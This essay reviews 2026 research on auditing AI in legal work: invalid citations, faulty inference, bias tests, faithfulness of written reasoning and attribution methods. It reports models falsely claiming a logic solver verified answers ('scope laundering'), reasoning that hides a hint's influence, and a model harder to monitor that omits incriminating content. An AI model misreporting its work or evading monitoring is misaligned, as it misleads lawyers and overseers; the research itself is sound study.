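A brief can cite a real decision and describe it accurately, but the decision may still have no value as legal authority. In *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a federal appeals court set aside its own judgment after rehearing the case. Someone checking a brief that cites the original opinion won't discover this by reading that opinion alone. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that records how later courts treated each decision.

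Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey which found that the strongest models still sometimes rely on decisions that a court has set aside. CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. Commercial citators do, but they require a paid subscription. The non-profit behind CourtListener is building a free citator and testing it against a set of good and bad law prepared with more than 80 volunteer experts. Until that citator is available, the salesman could check for free that the cases against him exist, but would probably have to pay to find out whether they are still good law.

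### Faulty inference

A language model can cite authorities that are real, accurately described and in force, and still misapply them. For example, a salesman's contract might require him to return "all materials" on request, and the model might conclude that he is also forbidden to use customers' names he remembers. That conclusion follows only if "materials" includes memories, which the contract never says.

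Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this kind of error in real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement follows from the clause, conflicts with it, or neither. In the original dataset, annotators had labelled the examples as a lawyer might read them. The researchers relabelled 400 of them by strict logic. If P is the clause and H the statement, then

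- H follows from P if "P and not H" is impossible
- H conflicts with P if "P and H" is impossible
- in all other cases the answer is "neither".

This moved 71 examples from "follows" to "neither". In one of them, the clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it, while the statement forbids any use except for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer would probably treat these as the same, but they are the same only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Modified versions of some statements brought the total to 610 examples. Even people trained in formal logic found the labelling difficult, and two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

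Five models then did the task in several ways. In the simplest, the model read the clause and the statement and gave an answer. In another, it translated both into formal logic, and the prompt told it to classify the example by running a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true. The researchers also ran an actual solver on the formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 63.1% of the examples right with the simple method and 83.0% with the logic, while that solver got 74.5%. Always answering "neither" would give 48%. The logic improved accuracy for three of the five models and slightly reduced it for the other two, although Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. The most common mistake with the simple method was to treat a statement as following from the clause when it needed an unstated assumption.

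The researchers call it *scope laundering* when a model reports "follows" or "conflicts" as the solver's answer, but the real solver returns "neither" for the same formulas. All five models did this, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen2.5 (28.6% excluding invalid formulas). The model's answer may still be right. Claude's answers were more accurate than the solver's, perhaps because Claude could fill in obvious assumptions that the formulas left out. But a lawyer who was told that a logic program had verified the answer would trust it for a bad reason.

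Scope laundering is also easy to expose, since anyone with the formulas can run the solver. Most legal work has no such mechanical test, so somebody has to judge the result as a whole. Harvey built its Legal Agent Benchmark to measure how well agents do this kind of work, using more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of law. In each task, an agent gets an instruction and a client's documents and has to produce finished work. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the leading models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in the first results, from May 2026.

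That figure makes the models look worse than they are. Experts wrote about 75,000 grading criteria, or roughly 62 per task, and a model completes a task only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 8% of the tasks. Newer models may also do better. Still, a single missed point can lose a case. Harvey's separate research on AI-written briefs found that strong models sometimes concede points the client did not need to give up, or drop good arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice a missing argument.

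### Facts that should not matter

Facts that judges must legally ignore may also influence a model. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina et al., 2026) tested for this with an invented divorce under Czech law, which treats mothers and fathers alike in decisions about the care of children. The study asked four models to divide the children's time between the parents, who were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. Each prompt also attributed one of nine damaging facts to one parent, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children to Prague without the other's consent. Every combination was run 20 times, for a total of 720 prompts per model. Of the 2,880 answers, 2,494 were usable.

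The differences were largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. Here is the average share of the children's time that it gave to the parent with the damaging fact:

| Damaging fact | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards the other parent | 27.3% | 67.9% | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| Moving the children to Prague | 29.1% | 70.0% | 34.4% | 65.0% |
| Intravenous drug use | 19.4% | 5.3% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

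A violent Eve received more than twice as much time as a violent Adam, and the gap disappeared when the parents had neutral labels. For drug use, however, Eve received less time than Adam. The gap for moving the children is large even without names, so the names can't be its main cause. In both versions, the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less. The model may have favoured the parent who had done more of the caring, or it may have treated Parent2 as the mother.

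The other models showed smaller or less consistent differences, and Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and report no tests of statistical significance. Some of the numbers also look odd. Eve's 67.9% is close to 100% minus the 30% that Parent2 received, which could mean that the model sometimes listed the two shares in the wrong order. For a mother who repeatedly injures her children, GPT-5 nano's answers have an average of 5.5% and a standard deviation of 22.35. Eighteen answers of 0%, one of 10% and one of 100% would produce exactly those figures, and an answer giving such a mother sole care is probably a mistake. This is difficult to check because the researchers generally did not keep the full text of the answers. Even a mix-up would be worrying if it happened mainly when the parent was named Eve.

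In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026, a different Liu from the citation study) gave five models pairs of short stories that differed in one detail, and averaged ten answers to each version. One pair tested the tendency to think better of people because they are victims. A student lends her tablet to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The student behaves identically in both versions, but the models rated her moral character between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the tablet. In an earlier experiment with people, the difference was 0.5 points. The test did not measure sentencing, although a judge's view of the victim could well affect the sentence.

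The other stories tested prestige, and here the models were mostly less biased than people:

- **Occupation.** A doctor or a receptionist embezzles money. People gave the doctor about eight months more in prison. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more, while the other models that answered differed by three months or less, in both directions.
- **Credentials.** An expert from Yale or from Ohio State testifies that the defendant is fit to stand trial. On a ten-point scale of how likely a death sentence was, the expert's university made a difference of 1.5 points for people and 0.1 to 0.6 for the models.
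- **Company.** Employees sue a prestigious or an ordinary company for discrimination. The prestigious company had to pay about three times as much in the human benchmark, and between 1.6 and 3 times as much according to the models.

The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from earlier studies with different stories. A higher award against a famous company also may not be a bias, since US courts can often consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages. The bigger problem is that the models' answers varied widely between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. With only ten answers per version, chance alone could produce a large difference between two averages.

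### Which failures need an internal examination

Most of these mistakes are visible to someone who has only the model's answer and the right reference material. Hicks recommends a lookup, a careful reading or a citator, depending on the mistake. For the salesman's lawyer, the checks would be:

| Failure | What it might look like | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The main precedent does not exist | Looking it up |
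| Misdescribed authority | The precedent concerned a patent, not a customer list | Reading it |
| Invalid law | A higher court overturned the precedent | A citator |
| Faulty inference | The conclusion needs an assumption that nobody stated | Working through the argument |
| Improper fact | The model would have cleared a saleswoman | Nothing in the answer |

Checking a cited case can be slow, and automated tools for it are far from reliable, but the lawyer knows where to look. Interpretability would add little here. An internal sign that the model was inventing a case might save time, but somebody would still have to look the case up.

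If the model relied on the salesman's sex, its answer would not show it, and its written reasons probably would not either. A sensible first test is to run the case again with a woman's name, as Harašta and colleagues did, but their result for Parent2 shows where this kind of test runs into difficulty. Czech law allows a court to give weight to the fact that one parent did most of the caring, but not to prefer a parent for being the mother. The model could have relied on either consideration and given the same answer, because doing most of the caring is also a clue that Parent2 is the mother. The tester could add a sentence stating that Parent2 is the father, but the model would then be answering a question about a different family. Finding out whether it had treated Parent2 as a mother in the original case would require examining what the model computed when it gave that answer.

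## Whether a model's written reasons are the basis of its answer

If a model's written reasons reliably stated what its answer depended on, the salesman's lawyer could read them and nobody would need to examine activations. In 2026, several research groups tested whether written reasons do this, some of them on legal material.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020): "how accurately the explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another in producing the output. It may leave out unimportant details.

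Barez and colleagues give four conditions for a model's stated reasoning to be faithful. Each stated step must matter, so that replacing "he signed an agreement" with "he signed no agreement" could change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on an unstated motive. The reasoning must include every critical cause. It must also be sound by the standards of logic or law. This last condition fits badly with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a faithful account of a bad argument has to contain the bad argument. Treating legal correctness as a separate property is clearer.

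Plausibility is separate too, since it depends only on how convincing a reader finds the explanation. Here are four versions of the salesman's case. (In trade-secret law, a signed agreement is not enough for liability, because the list must also have been secret.)

| Written reason for "liable" | What the answer depended on | Faithful | Plausible | Legally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He signed an agreement and the list was secret | The word "stole" | No | Yes | Yes |
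| He signed an agreement, which is enough | The agreement | Yes | To a non-lawyer | No |
| He signed an agreement, which is enough | The word "stole" | No | To a non-lawyer | No |
| The brief contains "stole" eleven times | The word "stole" | Yes | No | No |

The model makes the same legal mistake in the two middle rows, but pointing it out helps the salesman's lawyer only if the explanation is faithful. If the answer depended on the agreement, the lawyer can point out that the list was public and expect the answer to change. If it depended on the word "stole", the model will still output "liable" even after the lawyer shows that the list was public. The top row is even worse for the lawyer, who finds nothing to correct.

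### Swapping the legal authority

A lawyer who wants to know the basis of a legal conclusion usually looks for the statute or case behind it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority that the model names. They ran seven open models (models that anyone can download and examine), with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, on four collections of legal material:

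- ECHR contains the facts of cases before the European Court of Human Rights. The model decides whether the state violated a particular article of the Convention.
- SCOTUS contains US Supreme Court opinions. The model decides whether an opinion belongs to a particular area of law.
- ContractNLI contains confidentiality agreements. The model decides whether an agreement includes a particular obligation.
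- CaseHOLD contains excerpts from US decisions that cite a precedent. The model picks the precedent's holding from five candidates.

In an illustrative ECHR case, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. The prompt asks whether this violated Article 8, which protects private life, and tells the model to reason step by step, name the authority it relies on and end with a verdict. The researchers keep the facts the same, replace Article 8 with Article 3, which prohibits torture, and compare the two verdicts. On CaseHOLD, they change only the name of the precedent, to "Doe v. Roe".

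They also decoded a provisional verdict from the model's activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning. On three of the collections, they converted the activation directly into probabilities for the possible answers. On ECHR, they counted words associated with each verdict among the most likely next tokens. The point of commitment was the earliest sentence from which the decoded verdict stayed the same until the end. They used this decoding to find when a verdict forms, and took the results of the swap from the final written verdicts.

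The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the collection. After the swap, the verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases on ECHR and SCOTUS, 43.3% to 50.0% on ContractNLI, and 0.0% to 21.7% on CaseHOLD. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. (The naming rate is high partly because the prompt demanded a name.)

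However, an unchanged verdict does not always show that the written reasons are unfaithful. Suppose the salesman had a duty of secrecy under both his contract and a statute, and the model relied on both. Removing either one would leave the verdict the same, even though written reasons citing both would be faithful.

The swap also changes the legal question, and both questions may have the same correct answer. On ContractNLI, the correct answers differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a model that answered every question correctly would change its verdict in 40% of cases. All the tested models changed their verdicts more often than that. Qwen3-8B changed 13 verdicts, eight among the 12 agreements where the verdict should have changed and five among the 18 where it should not.

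The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the correct answers differ, so a perfect model would change its verdict every time. Verdicts changed in 21.4% to 53.3% of these cases on ECHR, 33.3% to 66.7% on SCOTUS and 50.0% to 66.7% on ContractNLI. These rates are much stronger evidence than the headline figures, but some of the shortfall may come from ordinary mistakes, since a model could consider Article 3 properly and still get it wrong.

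A rough calculation suggests how much mistakes could explain. Qwen3-8B answered 88.9% of the original ECHR questions correctly. If it were equally accurate on both articles and its errors were independent, its verdict would change whenever it got both right or both wrong:

0.889² + 0.111² ≈ 0.80

The verdict actually changed in 48.1% of cases. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only about 30 cases, but mistakes alone probably do not explain the gap. The model may have responded to something general about the facts, such as how badly the state had treated the applicant, regardless of which article the prompt named.

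The CaseHOLD result is the most striking but also the least informative, because a good lawyer who saw "Doe v. Roe" in place of the real case name would still choose the same holding from the rest of the excerpt. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may be redundant.

A changed verdict can also be misleading. On ECHR, rewording the question without changing its meaning changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts.

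The decoded verdicts never settled before the model first named the authority, but this is little evidence against the possibility that models decide first and add the authority afterwards. The models generally named the authority in their opening sentence, and the researchers took their first reading at the end of a sentence, so the test had little chance of detecting an earlier decision.

Larger or more specialised models did not clearly do better. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest rate of changed verdicts on SCOTUS (76.7%) but a typical rate on ECHR (40.0%). A model trained for legal reasoning was no more sensitive overall than the general models. None of the seven models tested is close to the strongest commercial models.

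### Following a verdict sentence by sentence

The authority is only one part of a model's written reasoning. In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz studied the whole text of models' reasoning about 92 synthetic criminal cases, which Claude wrote for them. This was a five-day project on small models at the end of a training course, so its results are suggestive at best. The model had to assist a judge by reasoning about the case and then writing "guilty" or "innocent". In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. He said it was for his own use, but the law presumed that anyone with more than 28 grams intended to sell it.

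To find out which sentences of a model's reasoning affected its verdict, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model replace one sentence with an alternative, continue from there and reach a new verdict. They did this for the 18 cases in which the model's verdict varied most between runs. Replacing some sentences made almost no difference, while replacing others changed the results drastically. The influential sentences mostly recalled facts of the case, whereas in earlier research on mathematical reasoning they mostly planned the next steps or expressed doubt.

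Researchers inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning and recorded whether "guilty" or "innocent" was more probable as the next word. In a cocaine case, a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia made "guilty" much more probable. The next sentence mentioned the defendant's innocent explanations for his scale and bags, and the two words returned to about equal probability. In some cases, the more probable verdict changed late in the reasoning. If the verdict had been fixed at the start and the reasoning written to justify it, the probabilities should have been much steadier. But even when the probabilities change with each stated fact, the verdict can still be influenced by something the written reasoning never mentions.

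They also trained probes to predict the leaning from the model's activations, without interrupting the text. On new cases, the best kind of probe got the direction right for up to 95% of sentences. Always predicting the more common direction would have scored about 76%, judging by some failed probes that scored about 24%, apparently by always predicting the less common one. The probe shows an auditor which way the model was leaning, but not why.

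Different measures of a sentence's importance agreed poorly. Attention, which is how heavily a model draws on earlier text when it processes later text, had a correlation of only 0.23 with the results of replacing sentences. That corresponds to about 5% of the variation. Another measure was to delete a sentence and see how the probabilities of later sentences changed. The researchers saw little overlap between the sentences that different measures picked out, but they judged this by eye and had used different models for different measures. The disagreement may therefore come more from differences between the models than between the measures. Until someone repeats the comparison on a single model, a lawyer should be wary of an expert who has used only one of these tools to find "the sentence that decided the case".

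### Results for newer reasoning models

Developers now train many models to write long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models of this kind on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The share of these cases in which the written reasoning acknowledged the influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

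How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim about their own previous answer 35.5% of the time. The professor's opinion is the most relevant to law, since briefs often contain confident statements about what leading experts think.

These percentages depend on how one measures them. Two automatic methods of classifying the same answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. An earlier study with less explicit hints reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% here. A vendor's claim that its product is "80% faithful" would therefore mean little without details of the test.

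Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer shown to the user separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A keyword search is crude, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap matters because lawyers often can't see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface for developers returns only summaries of the reasoning, and that Anthropic's omits it by default for some models. The salesman's lawyer might therefore receive the part of the output least likely to mention what influenced the answer.

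In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted the output as faithful if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer and the text never switched sides without explanation. Across 12 open reasoning models and seven kinds of task, 50.27% of outputs met both conditions. Legal questions had the highest rate, 70.17%, although rates for individual models ranged from 39.58% to 91.04%.

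The high score for law may partly mean that bad legal arguments easily persuade these models. Under Han and colleagues' test, a model passes if it accepts the argument with the planted error and gives the wrong answer, but fails if it notices the error, explains it and keeps its original answer, because the argument did not change its answer. The researchers suggest that legal questions allow several defensible lines of reasoning, so a model can follow a new one without contradicting itself. They also found almost no relationship between faithfulness and accuracy after allowing for differences between models and tasks, so a product's record of correct answers is not a guide to whether its reasons are faithful.

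Training may make a model's written reasons less faithful. In two models that had already learned from worked examples, faithfulness scores fell from 60.05% to 46.32% and from 61.38% to 50.93% after developers added reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. A legal model can also learn to rationalise from its training examples. *JPO* (2026) trained a model to predict criminal judgments using explanations by a "teacher" model that could see the real judgment. In early experiments, the teacher argued backwards from the outcome. Making it reason forwards improved the trained model's sentencing predictions and made its predictions respond more consistently when lawyers edited a decisive fact.

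Perhaps the best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hints and planted errors are artificial, and that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. If a model's stated reason for finding the salesman liable is the agreement, an observer would predict a different answer for a salesman who signed nothing. They tested 18 leading models and found that the explanations consistently improved predictions but remained imperfect. Written reasons therefore contain information about how a model reaches its answers. That is useful for a court choosing a product, but the salesman's lawyer needs to know whether the reasons are right in the salesman's case.

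### The dispute over written reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone is never enough to explain an output, because its failures are systematic. In one of their examples, a model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup, combining a rough estimate of the sum with other features. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

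In the addition example, the answer is right and the described method would produce it, so only examining the model's internals could reveal that it used a different method. Other failures are visible in the text, for instance when a model miscalculates a length as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction.

The proposed cause of the mismatch between a model's written reasons and its computation is that the model computes many things in parallel, while a text presents one step after another. Several internal routes may lead to the same answer, and the text usually describes only one. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models. They also defend holding models to a stricter standard than human judges, whose thoughts nobody may freely inspect.

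The best argument that a model's written reasons are the basis of its answer is that, on hard tasks, writing them is part of the computation. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can perform before it outputs a token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them again. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a claim is out of time, and the limitation period was suspended three times. If the model cannot work out the deadline without writing down the dates, those dates are among the causes of its answer, and a reader can check them.

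Barez and colleagues accept much of this and want researchers to establish which tasks it holds for. They also recommend continued monitoring, in which people or software read the written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out what monitoring requires. The model must need the reasoning for complex tasks, and the text must be readable and reflect the actual computation. The monitor must then detect the harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone.

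This reply is convincing for monitoring but only partly helps with legal explanation. Someone who monitors 10,000 answers for sex bias benefits even if the bias appears in the written reasoning in only a tenth of the affected cases, because a few clear examples are enough to start an investigation. The salesman's lawyer has only one answer, and learns very little from its reasoning unless it includes a claim such as that men are more likely to steal customer lists, which would be excellent grounds for a challenge.

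Text that a model needs to reach its answer can also be uninformative. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to use meaningless filler, such as dots, solved problems they had failed without it. The extra tokens let the models do more computation, but a reader would have learned nothing from them.

The newest models weaken the reply further because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough and is not specific to legal work. But a lawyer could decide whether a confidentiality clause covers customer lists in less time than that, so a model of this kind might not need to write out its reasoning on such a point.

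OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over the content of its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found this largely in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has similar concerns about its most powerful models, as does Google DeepMind about Gemini 4 Argon, although Google still describes Argon's reasoning as legible and informative.

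Most of the tests described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024) that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. Bhan and colleagues tried to check the match directly by asking models questions that need an intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, and a good explanation would name Ingmar Bergman. They took the name from the model's explanation and searched for it in the model's activations at the places where earlier research had located such steps. When the models answered correctly, the name was found in 48.4% to 68.8% of cases, depending on the model. A missing name may mean that the model took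 a shortcut from the film to the country, or only that the search failed. Even when the name is present, the model may not have used it.

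## Measuring which facts in a case an answer depends on

Instead of trusting a model's written reasons, an auditor can delete facts from a case one at a time and see whether the answer changes. This can miss facts that back each other up, such as a salesman's confidentiality agreement and an email in which he also promised secrecy, because the answer may not change when only one is deleted. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore picked ten phrases in each case and removed them in every possible combination, producing 1,024 versions of the case. They concluded that over half of what influenced the models' answers should not have counted, even when the answers were right.

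### Turning masked cases into weights

To mask a phrase, the researchers replace the numbers that represent it at the model's input with a fixed set of numbers meant to carry no information. They then calculate a score for one possible answer, such as "assault". If the answer is a single token with probability p, the score is

v = log(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The score of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' scores.

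Suppose that a case has only two phrases of interest, "axe" and "death", and that the score for "assault" is 0 with neither phrase, 1.0 with "axe" alone, 0.5 with "death" alone and 1.2 with both. The phrases add less together than the 1.5 one would expect from their separate effects. To account for this, the method gives a weight to each phrase and another to the pair. The pair's weight applies only when both phrases are present, so it is called an AND interaction. In general, the AND weight of a set of phrases S is

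I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of phrases in the two sets. For the example, this gives:

- I(axe) = 1.0 − 0 = 1.0
- I(death) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
- I(axe, death) = 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.3

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) explains the last number more intuitively, as the effect of one phrase when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. Here "death" adds 0.2 to a text that mentions the axe and 0.5 to a text that does not, so the difference is −0.3. Dividing each joint weight equally among its phrases gives the SHAP values, which are 0.85 for "axe" and 0.35 for "death". Those two values alone do not show that the effects overlap.

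The method also uses OR interactions, whose weight applies when at least one phrase in the set is present. They suit facts that can replace each other, like the salesman's agreement and his email. A program splits every score into an AND part and an OR part and calculates weights for both. Since many splits are possible, it looks for the one whose weights have the smallest total, ignoring their signs.

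### The ratio of reliable effects

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases by majority vote. A *relevant* phrase directly supports the judgment, an *irrelevant* one gives background such as the time of day, and a *forbidden* one describes something that should not influence the judgment, such as another person's crime. An AND weight counts as reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR weight is divided equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' share is reliable. The researchers ignore very small weights and calculate

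reliable ratio = (sum of reliable weights) / (sum of all weights)

again without regard to sign. If "axe" is relevant and "death" is forbidden, the ratio in the example is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 1.0 / 1.8, or 56%.

That calculation used only AND weights. OR weights can reproduce the same four scores in other ways:

| Weights | Total | Reliable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| axe 1.0, death 0.5, both −0.3 | 1.8 | 56% |
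| axe 0.7, death 0.2, either 0.3 | 1.2 | 71% |
| axe 0.5, either 0.5, both 0.2 | 1.2 | 63% |

The program would reject the first row because its total is larger, but it would provide no basis for preferring the second row to the third. The model behaves the same way in all three, so the ratio depends partly on how one chooses to describe that behaviour.

### What the audit found

Chen and colleagues tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. They drew 100 cases from each of five collections, two in English and three in Chinese, and two senior legal experts chose the ten phrases in each case. The researchers judged that none of the models, including the legal ones, had a high enough reliable ratio.

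They also measured how far positive and negative weights cancel out. In the AND-only example, the weights add up to 1.2 and their absolute values add up to 1.8, so 1 − 1.2/1.8, or 33%, cancels. The measured figure was above 60% in 14 of 15 combinations of model and collection, and reached 98% for Qwen on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The exception was SaulLM on the same collection, at 30%. Chen and colleagues interpret cancellation as a sign that the model's judgment is ambiguous, but a negative weight can also mean only that two facts overlap. In the second row of the table, nothing cancels, although the scores are the same.

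Their main example is a real Chinese case with the names changed. Andy and Bob deceived Charlie, and the three argued. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. Asked what crime Andy had committed, SaulLM answered "assault" and BAI-Law answered "intentional injury", which the researchers accept as correct under the laws of the two countries.

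SaulLM's score for "assault" depended partly on what Andy had done, with AND weights of 0.47 for "slightly injured" and 0.33 for "bit". But the largest weights were for phrases from Bob's part of the story, −1.04 for "death" and 0.93 for "with a shovel". Only 41.5% of the effects were reliable for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised associations between striking words and charges without identifying who did what.

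### The robbery case

In another example, about bias, two men with a knife rob Andy, a judge, as he walks home late at night. SaulLM answered that the men had committed robbery. When the researchers changed Andy's job from judge to volunteer, the model answered "Not mentioned". The victim's job has no bearing on whether this was robbery, so the answer should not have changed.

The researchers attribute it to the interactions that involve Andy's occupation, and point especially to the joint weight of his occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", which fell from 0.22 to 0.06. Their results for other occupations cast doubt on this explanation:

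| Andy's occupation | SaulLM's answer | Joint weight | Reliable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robbery | 0.22 | 81.4% |
| Lawyer | Robbery | Not listed | 82.6% |
| Policeman | Robbery | 0.20 | 84.2% |
| Programmer | Not mentioned | 0.22 | 82.9% |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | 0.06 | 84.0% |

The joint weight was the same for the programmer as for the judge, but the answer was different. The weight probably didn't reflect this difference because the researchers analysed only the score for "robbery", not the score for "Not mentioned". A model changes its answer when another answer scores higher than the first.

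The reliable ratio would not have revealed the problem. It was higher in the volunteer case, where the answer was wrong, than in the judge case, where it was right. The joint weight that the researchers blame for the bias also counts as reliable, because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and the occupation is merely irrelevant. The rule for AND weights allows a victim's job to have any amount of influence as long as the set also includes a relevant phrase.

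Replacing one word and reading the answer exposed the bias, and this doesn't require access to the model's weights. A tester still has to check that a change in the answer matters. In another of the study's cases, changing the defendant from a lawyer to a programmer changed the answer from "larceny" to "theft", which many lawyers would regard as two names for the same thing.

### What an exact fit shows

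Chen and colleagues defend the method with a theorem that the weights reproduce the model's score exactly for all 1,024 versions of a case. They take this as partial support for treating the weights as the patterns the model uses, but the theorem holds for any list of scores. Suppose the four scores in the two-phrase example came from rolling a die: 3 with neither phrase, 1 with "axe", 6 with "death" and 2 with both. The formula gives a starting value of 3 and weights of −2, 3 and −2, which reproduce all four rolls. It can always match the scores because it has as many adjustable numbers as there are scores. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) explains that the alternating plus and minus signs in the formula are the only ones that guarantee this match.

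The testable claim is that a few weights are enough. Random answers would usually need all 2,048 weights, so a model whose answers need only 50 has a regularity worth knowing about. Chen and colleagues report that only about 0.5% of the weights were large, and cite a mathematical proof that large weights should be rare.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the model becomes more confident as it sees more of the input. This may hold on average, but it fits poorly with the assault case, where revealing "death" while the other phrases were masked made the model less confident. The procedure also favours sparse results. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) describes choosing the split between AND and OR by minimising the total weight, and Chen and colleagues also trained the numbers that replace masked phrases to make the weights as sparse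 as possible.

The small weights may also matter when added together. In a case about a punch, the 50 largest of SaulLM's 2,048 weights averaged 0.078 in size, and the rest averaged 0.005. The top 50 add up to about 3.9, while the other 1,998 add up to about 10. Many of the small weights probably cancel out, and only some apply to any one version of the case. Still, a reliable ratio that leaves them out describes only part of what the method measured.

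Noise adds to the uncertainty. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) notes that small disturbances in a model's output can significantly change the weights, especially those of large sets. Calculating the AND weight of all ten phrases involves adding and subtracting 1,024 scores. If each score had an independent error of 0.01, the weight would typically be off by √1,024 × 0.01 = 0.32, as large as many of the effects in the assault case.

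Even a short, accurate formula would not show how the model computes its answer. The method uses only inputs and outputs, so two models that produce the same scores through different internal computations get identical weights. The weights are a useful summary of the model's behaviour on one masked case, but "inference patterns" is too strong a name for them.

### Masked text and disputed labels

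The weight of −1.04 for "death" does not mean that the word lowered the score by 1.04 in the actual case. An AND weight for a single phrase compares a text in which the other nine phrases are all masked with one in which all ten are. With those nine gone, the text about Andy and Bob reads roughly like this:

> Andy … Charlie … and … Charlie, causing Charlie to be … Bob … Charlie …, … Charlie and causing Charlie's death.

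The text no longer says what Andy did, so even a careful reader would have to guess his crime from the death. The effect of "death" in the full case is the sum of every AND weight whose set includes it, plus its own OR weight. In the two-phrase example that is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, the same number an auditor would get by deleting only "death" from the full text. This number is more useful to the salesman's lawyer, who wants to know about the actual file.

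The masked texts are also unlike anything in a model's training data. Replacing a phrase with numbers that correspond to no word may make the model behave strangely, and this may account for some of the measured effects.

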